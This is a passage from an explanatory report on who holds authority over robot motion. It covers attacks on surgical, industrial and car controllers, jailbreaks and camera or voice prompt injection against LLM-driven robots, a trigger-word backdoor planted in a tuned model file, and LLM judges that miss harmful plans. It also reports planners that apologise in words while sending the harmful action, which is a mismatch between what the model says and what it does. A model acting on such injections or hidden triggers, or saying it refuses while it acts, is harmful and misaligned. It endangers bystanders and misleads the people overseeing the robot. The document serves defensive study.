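Here *c*ₙ is the command the motor receives. A check at stage *k* establishes that *c*ₖ is safe, but it establishes that *c*ₙ is safe only if every later stage keeps a safe command safe. The builder therefore has to trust every component after the check or put the check at stage *n*, the last point where the command can change. On the Raven, the check was the last calculation in the control software, but the command then passed through the operating system, the cable and the interface board.

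Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend checking commands in the lower layers, just before the robot executes them, because an attacker would then have to compromise the hardware controllers. Their detector predicts how each command will move the arm and looks for any jump of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds. In simulations of the altered motor commands, it caught 99.8% of harmful cases, compared with 81.0% for the robot's own checks, but it also raised more false alarms, at 11.8% compared with 4.6%. They did not show it working on the interface board, where the small processor might be too slow, and suggested adding dedicated trusted hardware.

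### False readings from the joints

A check at the last point in the command path still relies on sensors to determine where the arm is. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, studied this dependence using recordings from a real Raven. They simulated tampering with the software's target position, the motor torque after the safety check, and the joint position that the robot reports. They measured how far the tool had to deviate before a monitor could reliably distinguish tampering from normal operation, and took 1 millimetre as the largest error acceptable in surgery.

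One monitor compared the desired position with the reported one. It could detect altered torque at 0.53 millimetres, but an altered desired position only at 2.85 millimetres, because a good controller follows a false target closely and the two positions differ little. A second monitor compared torque with reported movement. It detected false position reports at 0.81 millimetres but missed altered torque. A robot would need both monitors to detect changes to all three signals.

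False position reports cause the controller to correct an error that does not exist, which moves the arm out of place. A monitor that checks only the commands may find nothing wrong, since they are the proper response to the false reading. Such reports are especially troublesome for autonomous robots, which have no surgeon at the controls who might notice the problem on video.

These detection figures also understate the problem of false alarms. They mark the point where a monitor scores a tampered stretch of data higher than a clean one nine times out of ten. A monitor that checks the robot every 227 milliseconds makes nearly 16,000 decisions an hour, so even one false alarm per thousand decisions would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. When Zhang and colleagues fixed an acceptable alarm rate, their machine-learning detector had no workable setting for detecting false position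 reports. The study did not include attacks on a moving robot, and it used a model to reconstruct the arm's response to the two kinds of altered command.

### Valid commands and false settings

A changed setting can misdirect an industrial arm, just as a wrong wheel radius can make a delivery robot drive too fast. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) exploited software flaws in the controller of a widely used industrial robot. They showed that an attacker could violate three requirements for the robot: precise sensing, correct execution of the control program, and safety for people nearby. *Breaking the Laws of Robotics* (2017), a conference talk on the same work, lists altered products, a damaged robot, stolen industrial secrets and injured people among the possible results.

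Some of these attacks do not need a forged movement command. Calibration settings relate a sensor's reading to the true angle of a joint. Suppose someone shifts this setting by 0.1 degrees at the base of an arm that reaches 1 metre. The tip will miss its target by

1,000 mm × 0.1 × π/180 ≈ 1.7 mm

The controller's readings contain the same error, so a log of commands and positions would look normal while each hole the arm drilled was 1.7 millimetres out of place.

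Control parameters determine how strongly the motors respond to an error. In the simplest kind of controller,

torque = *K* × (desired angle − measured angle)

If someone raises *K*, the same error produces a larger torque. The arm may then overshoot its target or oscillate, and could hit a person or a workpiece that the programmed path avoids. The program is unchanged, so an engineer who compares it with a clean copy will find no difference.

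A false status display can endanger people by misleading the operator. Quarta and colleagues list correctly informing the operator as one of their safety requirements. If the screen wrongly shows that the motors are off, a technician may reasonably step within range of the arm, and its next legitimate movement could injure someone. A map of what can cause harm should therefore include any display that people use to decide where it is safe to stand.

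Stricter command checks would not catch any of these three changes. The builder needs to control who may change the settings and to check the result independently, for instance by measuring a finished part or wiring a motor-power light to the power circuit.

The experiment covered one robot model. In the paper's conclusion, quoted in Boing Boing's *Industrial robotics security is really, really terrible* (2017), the researchers call the design representative of a de facto standard but say they plan to test other manufacturers' controllers to confirm that the approach generalises. Their white paper, *Rogue Robots* (2017), reports that ABB Robotics welcomed their suggestions and began work on a response for its current products.

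### What the receiving component checked

In the car and surgical robot experiments, the receiving component usually checked that a message was well formed and accepted its origin on trust.

| Receiver | What it checked | What it trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Computers on the Jeep's CAN bus | Message type and checksum; in some cases, speed or contradictions | That the message came from the right device |
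| Jeep gateway chip | No signature on new firmware | That the firmware came from the manufacturer |
| Raven II network software | Format, order and size of movement | That the packet came from the surgeon |
| Raven II interface board | No verification of the command's integrity | That the command was the one the software had approved |

Engineers designed most of these checks to catch accidental errors. A checksum detects data corrupted by electrical noise on a cable, and a sequence number helps the receiver handle packets that arrive late. Neither stops an attacker who fills in both values correctly. Some of the Jeep's messages had an extra checksum that Valasek and Miller called very complicated, but they recovered the formula from the parking computer's firmware, and it worked for all the messages they wanted to send.

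The few checks on the size and context of commands clearly limited the attacks' effects. The Raven's current limit slowed excessive movements, and the Jeep's speed rule confined the most dangerous effects to low speeds. Neither check required authenticating the sender. A builder who cannot add authentication to an old motor drive can still make it reject commands that are too large or inappropriate for the machine's state. Hardware can also enforce limits independently of the software.

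This problem will persist for some time because old equipment remains in use. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a later paper by the group that tested the industrial arm, notes that many factory devices were designed on the assumption that other components and the network could be trusted, and that owners cannot replace them quickly.

### Whether attackers get this far

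In all of these experiments, the researchers started with some access, such as a connection to the bus, a place on the network or a program on the control computer. Sceptics argue that the results exaggerate the danger because real attackers rarely have such access.

After Valasek and Miller attacked two cars through a physical connection, Toyota replied that the industry focused on preventing remote wireless attacks and that it believed its systems were secure. The Jeep experiment then showed a remote attack on another manufacturer's car. For industrial arms, NECSTLab's *Breaking… the laws of robotics* lists several entry points for attacks, including the network, physical access, and a computer compromised before it is connected to the robot. *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* (2017), a blog summary of the Quarta study, adds that most of these control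 systems date from a time when designers assumed they would be isolated from networks.

The case is weaker for surgical robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues call access to the control computer "quite probable" and cite real intrusions into hospitals. In one, attackers took over a blood gas analyser and used it to reach the rest of the network. Other researchers found that firewalls protecting surgical robots might crash when scanned for flaws. This is good evidence that attackers can get into hospital networks, but none of the cited intrusions reached a surgical robot.

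The objection is right about what the experiments measure. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(access) × P(harm given access)

and a laboratory attack provides evidence only about the second factor. Nobody can calculate the risk to a hospital from the Raven results alone. The first factor can also be small because of the work involved. The Jeep attack was the culmination of three years of research by two experts, although AI agents have since made it much faster to find flaws in robots.

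A builder should still take the second factor seriously, because the first can change without anyone touching the motors. When car makers added mobile connections to entertainment units, a bus that had been hard to reach became accessible from across the country. In the Triton attack, intruders reached safety controllers in a working industrial plant. Some components have access from the start, so a faulty navigation program, or an AI planner that has read a misleading notice, can send a harmful command without anyone breaking in. A motor drive that checks only the command's format will carry it out.

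## Experiments on AI models that plan and command motion

When a builder puts an AI model in charge of a robot, the danger depends on how much the model can make the robot do and on who else can direct the model.

### How much models can already do

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Across ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack.

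Real robots are harder to control. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, ranks general-purpose language models first and second, ahead of any system designed specifically for robots. But it counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models control of several simulated robots and a real Unitree Go2 robot dog. Some controls were high-level instructions, and others were direct motor commands.

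A language model therefore sometimes does more than pass a short written plan to an ordinary motion controller. If it writes a program, a gate has to assess loops and conditions whose effects depend on what the robot encounters, which is much harder than comparing a list of steps with an errand. The saved notes and code are also a path to the motors, because anyone who could edit them on a real robot could change how the model drives it the next time.

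### Harmful requests in 2024

A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to do something that its safety training should make it refuse. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, built RoboPAIR, a program that uses language models to write and refine such requests for robots. They tested it on three systems:

- NVIDIA's Dolphins, a model that writes driving plans from short video clips
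- a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner
- a Unitree Go2, whose voice assistant appeared to use the older GPT-3.5.

The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as blocking an emergency exit or running into a person, and tried each task five times. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on every system, but the criterion for success differed between systems. Dolphins only wrote dangerous plans, and no car moved. The Jackal's planner carried out actions through the robot's software, but in one task this meant choosing the most harmful place for a bomb. For the Go2, the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the robot physically performed the action.

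The simpler tests in the study are more informative than RoboPAIR's perfect score. When the researchers openly asked for a harmful action, the three systems complied in only 9 of 105 attempts. When they asked for much the same action with fewer details about its purpose, the systems complied in 101 of 105. A planner often cannot tell from the request alone whether a movement is safe, because walking forward one metre is harmless in an empty corridor but harmful if somebody is standing there.

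The Go2's assistant could call 24 functions, such as walking, sitting and taking a picture, and the researchers could assemble every harmful task from them. Unitree had included a function that switched off obstacle avoidance, so the planner could disable a protection against its own mistakes. With obstacle avoidance off, the robot would walk into whatever was in front of it.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* objects that jailbreaks like RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and significant access to the target model. This fairly describes the Dolphins test, where the attacker had the whole model, but it fits the Go2 test less well. There, RoboPAIR needed at most ten rounds per request, and the researchers delivered the results to the robot by voice. They first needed the assistant's hidden instructions, but the robot recited those when asked.

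### Refusing in words, then moving anyway

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a planner could refuse a request and still send the commands to carry it out. Their planner returned each answer in two parts, a reply for the robot to speak and a list of functions for it to execute. In one example, someone told GPT-3.5-turbo to attack a person with a knife. Its spoken reply was an apology, but its function list contained the movement.

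Software further down the chain executes the function list and ignores the apology. If *w* is the wording and *a* is the list of actions, then

movement = *g*(*a*)

and *w* does not appear on the right-hand side. A refusal is a boundary only if the builder makes the movement depend on it, for example by discarding the action list whenever the reply is a refusal. Even then, the protection works only when the model refuses.

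Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of attack with 277 harmful requests. The first gave the model a role in which harm seemed appropriate, the second exploited the gap between the model's words and its actions, and the third described a harmful act as a series of innocent-looking movements. GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful actions for 83%, 66% and 65% of requests respectively, compared with 25% for plain requests. The researchers then connected the same model to two real robot arms, a UR3e and a smaller myCobot, and tried 35 requests per attack. The arms carried out the harmful action 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for plain requests.

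One check compared the planner's words with its actions. On LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, attacks that exploited a gap between the two succeeded 21% of the time with the check, down from 36% without it. The check barely changed the success rate of attacks that described harm as innocent-looking movements, which went from 60% to 58%, because the model had agreed in words to do what it then did.

Both studies also found that jailbreaks written for chatbots transfer poorly to robots. In the BadRobot tests, they worked less often than direct requests because they conflicted with the model's instructions to act as a robot. Robey and colleagues found that the chatbot attack on which they based RoboPAIR succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts on the Jackal. Most of the failures occurred because the attack's requests did not fit the robot's software. A robot builder therefore can't rely on a model's score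 in a chatbot safety test.

### Orders from the surroundings

The people who attacked the robots in 2024 had permission to give them orders. But a robot's camera and microphone also pick up passers-by, who have no such permission.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team named BT6 steered a real Unitree Go2 through its standard camera and microphone, using two versions of Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian news report on the talk, phrases spoken near the robot entered the model's context and made it behave more aggressively. The team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. BT6 also showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour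 changed markedly after it read the code. The team did not break into the controller, steal a password or change the firmware.

BT6 demonstrated an attack through a camera that affected a robot's movement, which Nagaraja and colleagues had not done. Their attack used a camera in the building, while BT6 used the robot's own. Antipov reports no success rates, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

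BT6 also described robots that ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of earlier input. If an operator shouts "stop" at such a robot, the order goes through the component that the attacker has already influenced, but a stop button wired to the motor power would still work.

Spoken input can give access to more than the functions a planner is allowed to call. In December 2025, researchers gained root privileges on a Unitree humanoid through a prompt injection that took a single spoken or typed sentence, according to Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*. The AI agent then had authority over every program on the compromised computer. BT6 examined the Go2's firmware and found a skill named "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Two years earlier, Robey and colleagues had used such a command to make a Go2 walk into obstacles.

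### A trigger in a small file

An attacker can also change the model before anyone speaks to the robot. Many robots send their requests to a large general-purpose model on a server, together with a small file of tuned parameters that adapts the model to the robot's work. The plan then depends on three things:

plan = *F*(*W*, *P*, *x*)

Here *W* is the main model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), *P* is the robot's tuned file, and *x* is the request. In *MuTRAP* (2025, accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues changed only *P*. They assumed an attacker who can supply the tuning data or access the tuning process, but cannot touch the robot or the main model.

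With the altered file, a model planned normally unless the request contained a secret trigger word, which made it produce the attacker's plan. The researchers tested the method on seven open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, and gave each model two triggers. Each trigger worked 97% to 100% of the time, and the models produced safe plans for at least 99% of requests without a trigger.

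An acceptance test would probably miss the attack. In a simulator running six household tasks, average success rose slightly after the attack for all five models compared. Results for individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 97% to 62%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. A buyer who noticed these differences would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

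The study's own figures suggest a better test. Models with ten triggers also produced a harmful plan for up to 2.5% of words that were not triggers. If trials are independent, a buyer who adds 100 random words, one at a time, to ordinary requests has a chance of

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

of seeing at least one harmful plan. The chance could be lower for a file with fewer triggers, and somebody has to read the plans.

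The researchers tested the attack on a real robot in only one demonstration. They asked an arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple, and included a trigger word in the request. The plan started with the apple and a cutting board, and ended with using a toy knife on a toy hand. This shows that a real robot can execute such a plan, which there was little reason to doubt. The stronger finding is that a supplier can control a planner through a file that looks like a minor adjustment.

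### A second model as judge

In *PROTEA*, members of the same group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence in which a second language model reads each plan and decides whether it is malicious. To test this, they wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into 750 harmless household plans from a simulator. In the hardest cases, they scattered the harmful steps among harmless ones. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other things, and then use the cup to serve coffee.

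When the judge read the whole plan at once, it caught between 51% of harmful plans (with Microsoft's Phi-4) and 96% (with xAI's Grok-3-mini). Model size did not explain the difference, since OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini caught 94% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B caught 79%. Plans that threw away something important, such as keys or a phone, were the hardest to detect. This is a bad sign for delivery robots, because every step in such a plan is an ordinary action on the wrong object.

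The full version of PROTEA judges one step at a time and records how each object has changed. This helped the weaker judges, but with three of the stronger ones it mostly added false alarms, because they treated steps such as walking towards a rubbish bin as the start of something harmful. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%, while the judge caught about as many harmful plans as before.

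False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in a hospital, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and one plan in a thousand is harmful. In a thousand plans, it would raise about 50 false alarms and one correct alarm, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

Altaweel and colleagues tested the judge on plans with harm inserted by hand or with a language model's help, not on the output of a planner with a MuTRAP file. They also assume that the judge is trustworthy. If the judge comes from the same supplier as the planner, or receives the same misleading camera description, one attack could affect both. Such a judge is useful as an extra check, but fixed rules outside the model, which systems such as RoboGuard and AuthGuard-R use in different ways, don't depend on a second model's assessment of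 the plan.

### Model files belong on the map with firmware

A planner's weights determine what it does with each request, much as firmware does for a motor drive, so anyone who can replace them has authority over the robot's later movements. An authority map therefore needs an arrow to the planner from everyone who can write to its weights, tuned file, standing instructions or saved notes. It also needs an arrow from whoever supplies the tuning data, since supplying that data may be the MuTRAP attacker's only access.

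According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), attackers could obtain the key material behind the encryption of Unitree's firmware updates and alter the updates, which the robots would then trust. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's products as of 26 February 2026. If a manufacturer delivers model files in a similar way, an attacker could replace the planner as easily as the firmware.

A digital signature on the model file would stop a stranger from replacing it after release, but it would not prevent the MuTRAP attack, which poisons the model earlier, during tuning. The manufacturer could then unknowingly sign the poisoned file. Specialists can also read firmware, as Valasek and Miller did when they spent several weeks with the code of the Jeep's gateway chip and came to understand it. Nobody can yet find a trigger by reading a large model's weights in the same way, so the builder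 has to rely more on records of who trained the model and on what data.

When the main model runs on a provider's server, the provider can change *W* without changing any file on the robot, so a robot tested in March may have a different planner in April. The map should therefore include a separate arrow for the provider, and the owner should either contract for a fixed model version or repeat the tests after every change.

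Restoring a clean model file may not be enough if the robot learns from its own experience. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hidden trigger can stay inactive during testing, then cause a harmful action when the robot sees an ordinary-looking object. The robot can then record that action as a legitimate example, and later training on its records could teach the behaviour to the clean model.

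### Models with no plan to read

A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, so it may produce no written plan for a judge to read and no apology to compare with its actions.

Al Nahian and colleagues summarise attacks on language models and on models that plan and command motion, in which an attacker adds specially computed text to the instruction or places a computed patch in the camera's view. These additions often work for only one input, so the attacker must compute new ones when the task changes. Liu and colleagues add that success depends on the robot's position, the lighting and the arrangement of objects. This makes the attacks less dependable but also harder to rule out by testing, because a patch that does nothing from one angle may work from another.

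Small errors can also build up. Suppose false visual input shifts each movement of an arm by 1 millimetre, and the model issues ten movements a second. After five seconds the gripper is

10 × 5 × 1 mm = 50 mm

from where it should be, although no single movement would have broken a limit on speed or step size. Normally the model would see the growing error through the camera and correct it. It can't do so if the camera image is what the attacker has changed. A limit on the whole path, such as a region that the gripper may not enter, would catch some of these cases.

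Some newer systems predict what will happen before they act, as video or a compressed internal representation. A builder could use the prediction as a safety check and block any movement predicted to end in a collision. Liu and colleagues warn that a corrupted predictor can be wrong with high confidence, so the check could approve a dangerous movement. In systems that produce a prediction and an action together, the two may also not match, so a person watching the predicted video may see a safe movement while the motors receive commands for a different one. BadRobot describes a similar mismatch, in which the planner voiced an apology while the arm moved.

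The survey classifies attacks by where they enter and what they corrupt, which helps map them but doesn't establish how often they would work on a particular robot. A stronger reason for caution with vision-language-action models is that people can check so little of what happens between the camera and the motors.

### Results from real robots

| Experiment | Way in | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
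| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins | User's request | Written plans for recorded video | 35 of 35 |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal | User's request | Real vehicle and its planner | 35 of 35 |
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | User's speech | Real robot | 35 of 35 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | User's request | Planner output only | 65% to 83% |
| Zhang and colleagues, two arms | User's speech | Real robots | 69% |
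| BT6, Go2 | Nearby speech, QR code | Real robot | Demonstrated, no rate reported |
| Al Nahian and colleagues, seven models | Tuned file and trigger word | Planner output only | 97% to 100% |
| Al Nahian and colleagues, mobile arm | Tuned file and trigger word | Real robot | One demonstration |

The measured rates on real robots all come from 2024 and concern people who were entitled to give the robot orders. The real arms followed harmful instructions somewhat less often than the planner's output alone would suggest. Tests of written plans can therefore overstate the danger when the robot carries out plans poorly.

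### Telling an attack from a mistake

Language models make many mistakes even when nobody attacks them. In the MuTRAP study, planners that were not under attack achieved the goal in only 37% to 69% of simulated household tasks, depending on the model. If a robot puts a sample in the wrong place, the cause is probably an ordinary error rather than an attack.

Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by changing only the attacker's input. Al Nahian and colleagues ran the same planner with and without the trigger word, so the trigger caused the difference in harmful plans. The 23% of plain requests that the arms carried out in the BadRobot tests belong in neither group, because the planner interpreted the harmful orders correctly and followed them without being tricked.

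After an incident on a working robot, investigators have no run without the suspicious sign or phrase to compare it with. They could create one if the robot had stored the camera images, the recognised speech, the exact request to the model and the version of every model file. They would need to replay the task several times, because a model may answer the same request differently. Without those records, they cannot tell whether a misleading notice or a simple mistake sent the robot to the wrong room, because both result in a valid command to go there.

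A gate that keeps the pharmacy door closed during a laboratory errand works whether the command to open it came from a mistake or an attack. The cause matters afterwards, when choosing a fix, because retraining the model won't remove an attacker's sign from the wall.

### Better-aligned models

Many people expect the problem to shrink as companies improve alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its makers intend and refuse harmful requests. The BadRobot tests give this view some support, because they put the same requests to three OpenAI models:

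| Model | Plain request | Harmful role | Gap between words and actions | Innocent-looking movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

GPT-4o resisted all three attacks better than the older models did. It improved least against the attack that exploits mismatches between a model's words and its actions, so that attack became the most successful of the three. This may be because safety training had focused on what models write to people and covered action lists less well. Safety training on harmful actions might correct this.

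All three models are now old, so these rates should not be used for a robot that runs on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. BT6's demonstration comes close to repeating the early tests, with the same kind of robot that Robey and colleagues used but two 2026 models. It shows that attacks through the camera and microphone still worked. It is unknown whether they work less often than they would have in 2024.

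Progress in capability also pulls the other way. The chance that a harmful request leads to harm is

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(robot succeeds, given that it complies)

If better training halves the first factor from 80% to 40% while better control doubles the second from 30% to 60%, their product stays at 24%. These numbers are invented, but benchmark results for simulated and real robots suggest that the second factor is rising quickly.

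Some of the attacks would succeed even against a model that always refused to do harm. Such a model may act on a false notice that the nurses' station has moved, because delivering a package to another station isn't harmful in itself. In the MuTRAP attack, the altered file redirected the main model even though that model kept all of its original training. A model asked to walk forward may also lack the information that someone is standing behind the door.

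Better alignment still helps, since a planner that refuses more harmful requests sends fewer of them to the gate. But some of the easiest protections don't depend on the model's training. The Go2's assistant could switch off obstacle avoidance because Unitree had put that function on its list, and removing the function would have protected people however well the model was aligned.

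## Accident and attack investigations

After a serious accident, investigators can often get the design documents, the recorded data and interviews with the people who made the decisions. Researchers who attack a robot in a laboratory rarely have any of these. Accident reports can therefore explain both why somebody removed a check and what happened afterwards. The best-documented cases involve a radiotherapy machine, cars, an airliner and a petrochemical plant, where a computer controlled powerful equipment, as it does in a delivery robot.

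### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient was in great danger. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

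The Therac-20, an earlier model, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its software. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine's state. Some of that software came from earlier models, which had treated patients for years with no known overdose. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors because the company had tested the program extensively and software does not wear out.

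In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator, used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000.

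A different software fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable. Fixing the Tyler fault would not have prevented this accident, but an independent interlock could have prevented the overdoses at both sites.

The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for this. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that its software had the same editing fault. On that machine the fault blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, and nobody received an overdose.

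AECL was slow to accept that the software needed an independent check. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, its engineers suspected a faulty switch, changed the turntable's position sensing, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. After overdoses in Tyler, Texas, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key operators used to go back and edit an entry. Its final plan, in 1987, added hardware that could shut off the beam without relying on the software.

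### Tempe: three ways to brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers all three possible sources of a braking command: the Volvo's own emergency system, Uber's driving computer, and a test operator in the driver's seat.

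The Volvo's own emergency system could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but the companies disabled it whenever Uber's computer was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between them if both sent a braking command.

Uber's computer detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

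The computer detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could confirm the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

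The design therefore relied on the operator to notice an emergency without help. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

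Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but even a much less reliable system would have been better than none.

Removing the one-second delay would not have slowed the car much more before impact, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit at about 23 miles per hour, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

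Uber removed the delay, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system to monitor the driver's attention. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving. Uber resolved the earlier incompatibility by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority.

### 737 MAX: more authority, one sensor

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when it pointed too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

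On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found one of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors was misaligned. Its false readings caused MCAS, an automatic flight control system, to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again acted on a false reading, killing 157 people.

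Anchorage Daily News (2019) describes the Indonesian report's finding that Boeing increased the tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and only when it also had a high g-force reading. Boeing later expanded this authority to lower speeds, where g-forces stay low, and dropped the g-force condition, which removed MCAS's second source of evidence.

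The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation. After the pilots corrected the tail's position, MCAS could act again, and with *n* activations the total movement it could command was

2.5° × *n*

less whatever the pilots managed to reverse. Two activations without a correction between them would have used up about all of the tail's nose-down travel. A limit on each command therefore gave little protection against a sequence of commands, as with a robot arm that drifts one millimetre at a time.

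Boeing expected the pilots to provide the remaining check. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says the company followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had rated the hazard as "major", a category below catastrophic, and investigators found that its assumptions about pilots did not support that rating once MCAS acted repeatedly. The pilots also had to diagnose the problem while other warnings were going off. As in Tempe, the designers relied on a human response as a safeguard without making sure that people could respond in time.

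The Indonesian report concluded that MCAS needed a fail-safe design with redundancy. Afterwards, according to World of Aviation, Boeing announced that MCAS would compare both sensors. The company also limited it to one activation for each high-angle event and ensured that pilots could always overcome its effect by pulling back on the control column. These last two changes limit what MCAS can do even if both sensors agree but are wrong.

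### Triton: the key left in the switch

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in an emergency. According to an FBI notice, they used malicious software known as Triton in June and again in August. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute.

Engineers occasionally need to change a safety controller's program. On this model, a physical key switch determined whether the controller would accept a new one. This is a good check because a remote attacker can't turn a key in a cabinet. But according to Dragos, the switch was in program mode during the attack. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* adds that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against standard practice. The plant's staff may have found both convenient for maintenance, though the public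 accounts don't explain either.

*HatMan*, an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that altering a plant's ability to fail safely could lead to physical harm. Nobody was hurt in this case. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the intrusion caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. Mandiant, the security company that investigated the August shutdown, found that the controllers had stopped the plant after a comparison between their redundant processors failed. The attackers' mistake had triggered a check that engineers included to detect faulty hardware.

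The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advised owners to keep the safety system on an isolated network, leave program mode off except during planned work, and show an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a switch was in program mode. The alarm is the most useful of these for a robot builder to copy. People who depend on a check should be able to see when a maintenance setting has removed it, since the technician who turned the setting on may have left.

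### Who may advise a driverless car

Robotaxis are the closest recent cases to the delivery robot, because remote workers can influence what the vehicle does. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these workers are allowed to do. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice and that nobody can remotely operate a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator. Waymo replied that its remote agents only advise and that the car can reject their suggestions.

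An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how much authority a remote agent's advice can have over a driverless car. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

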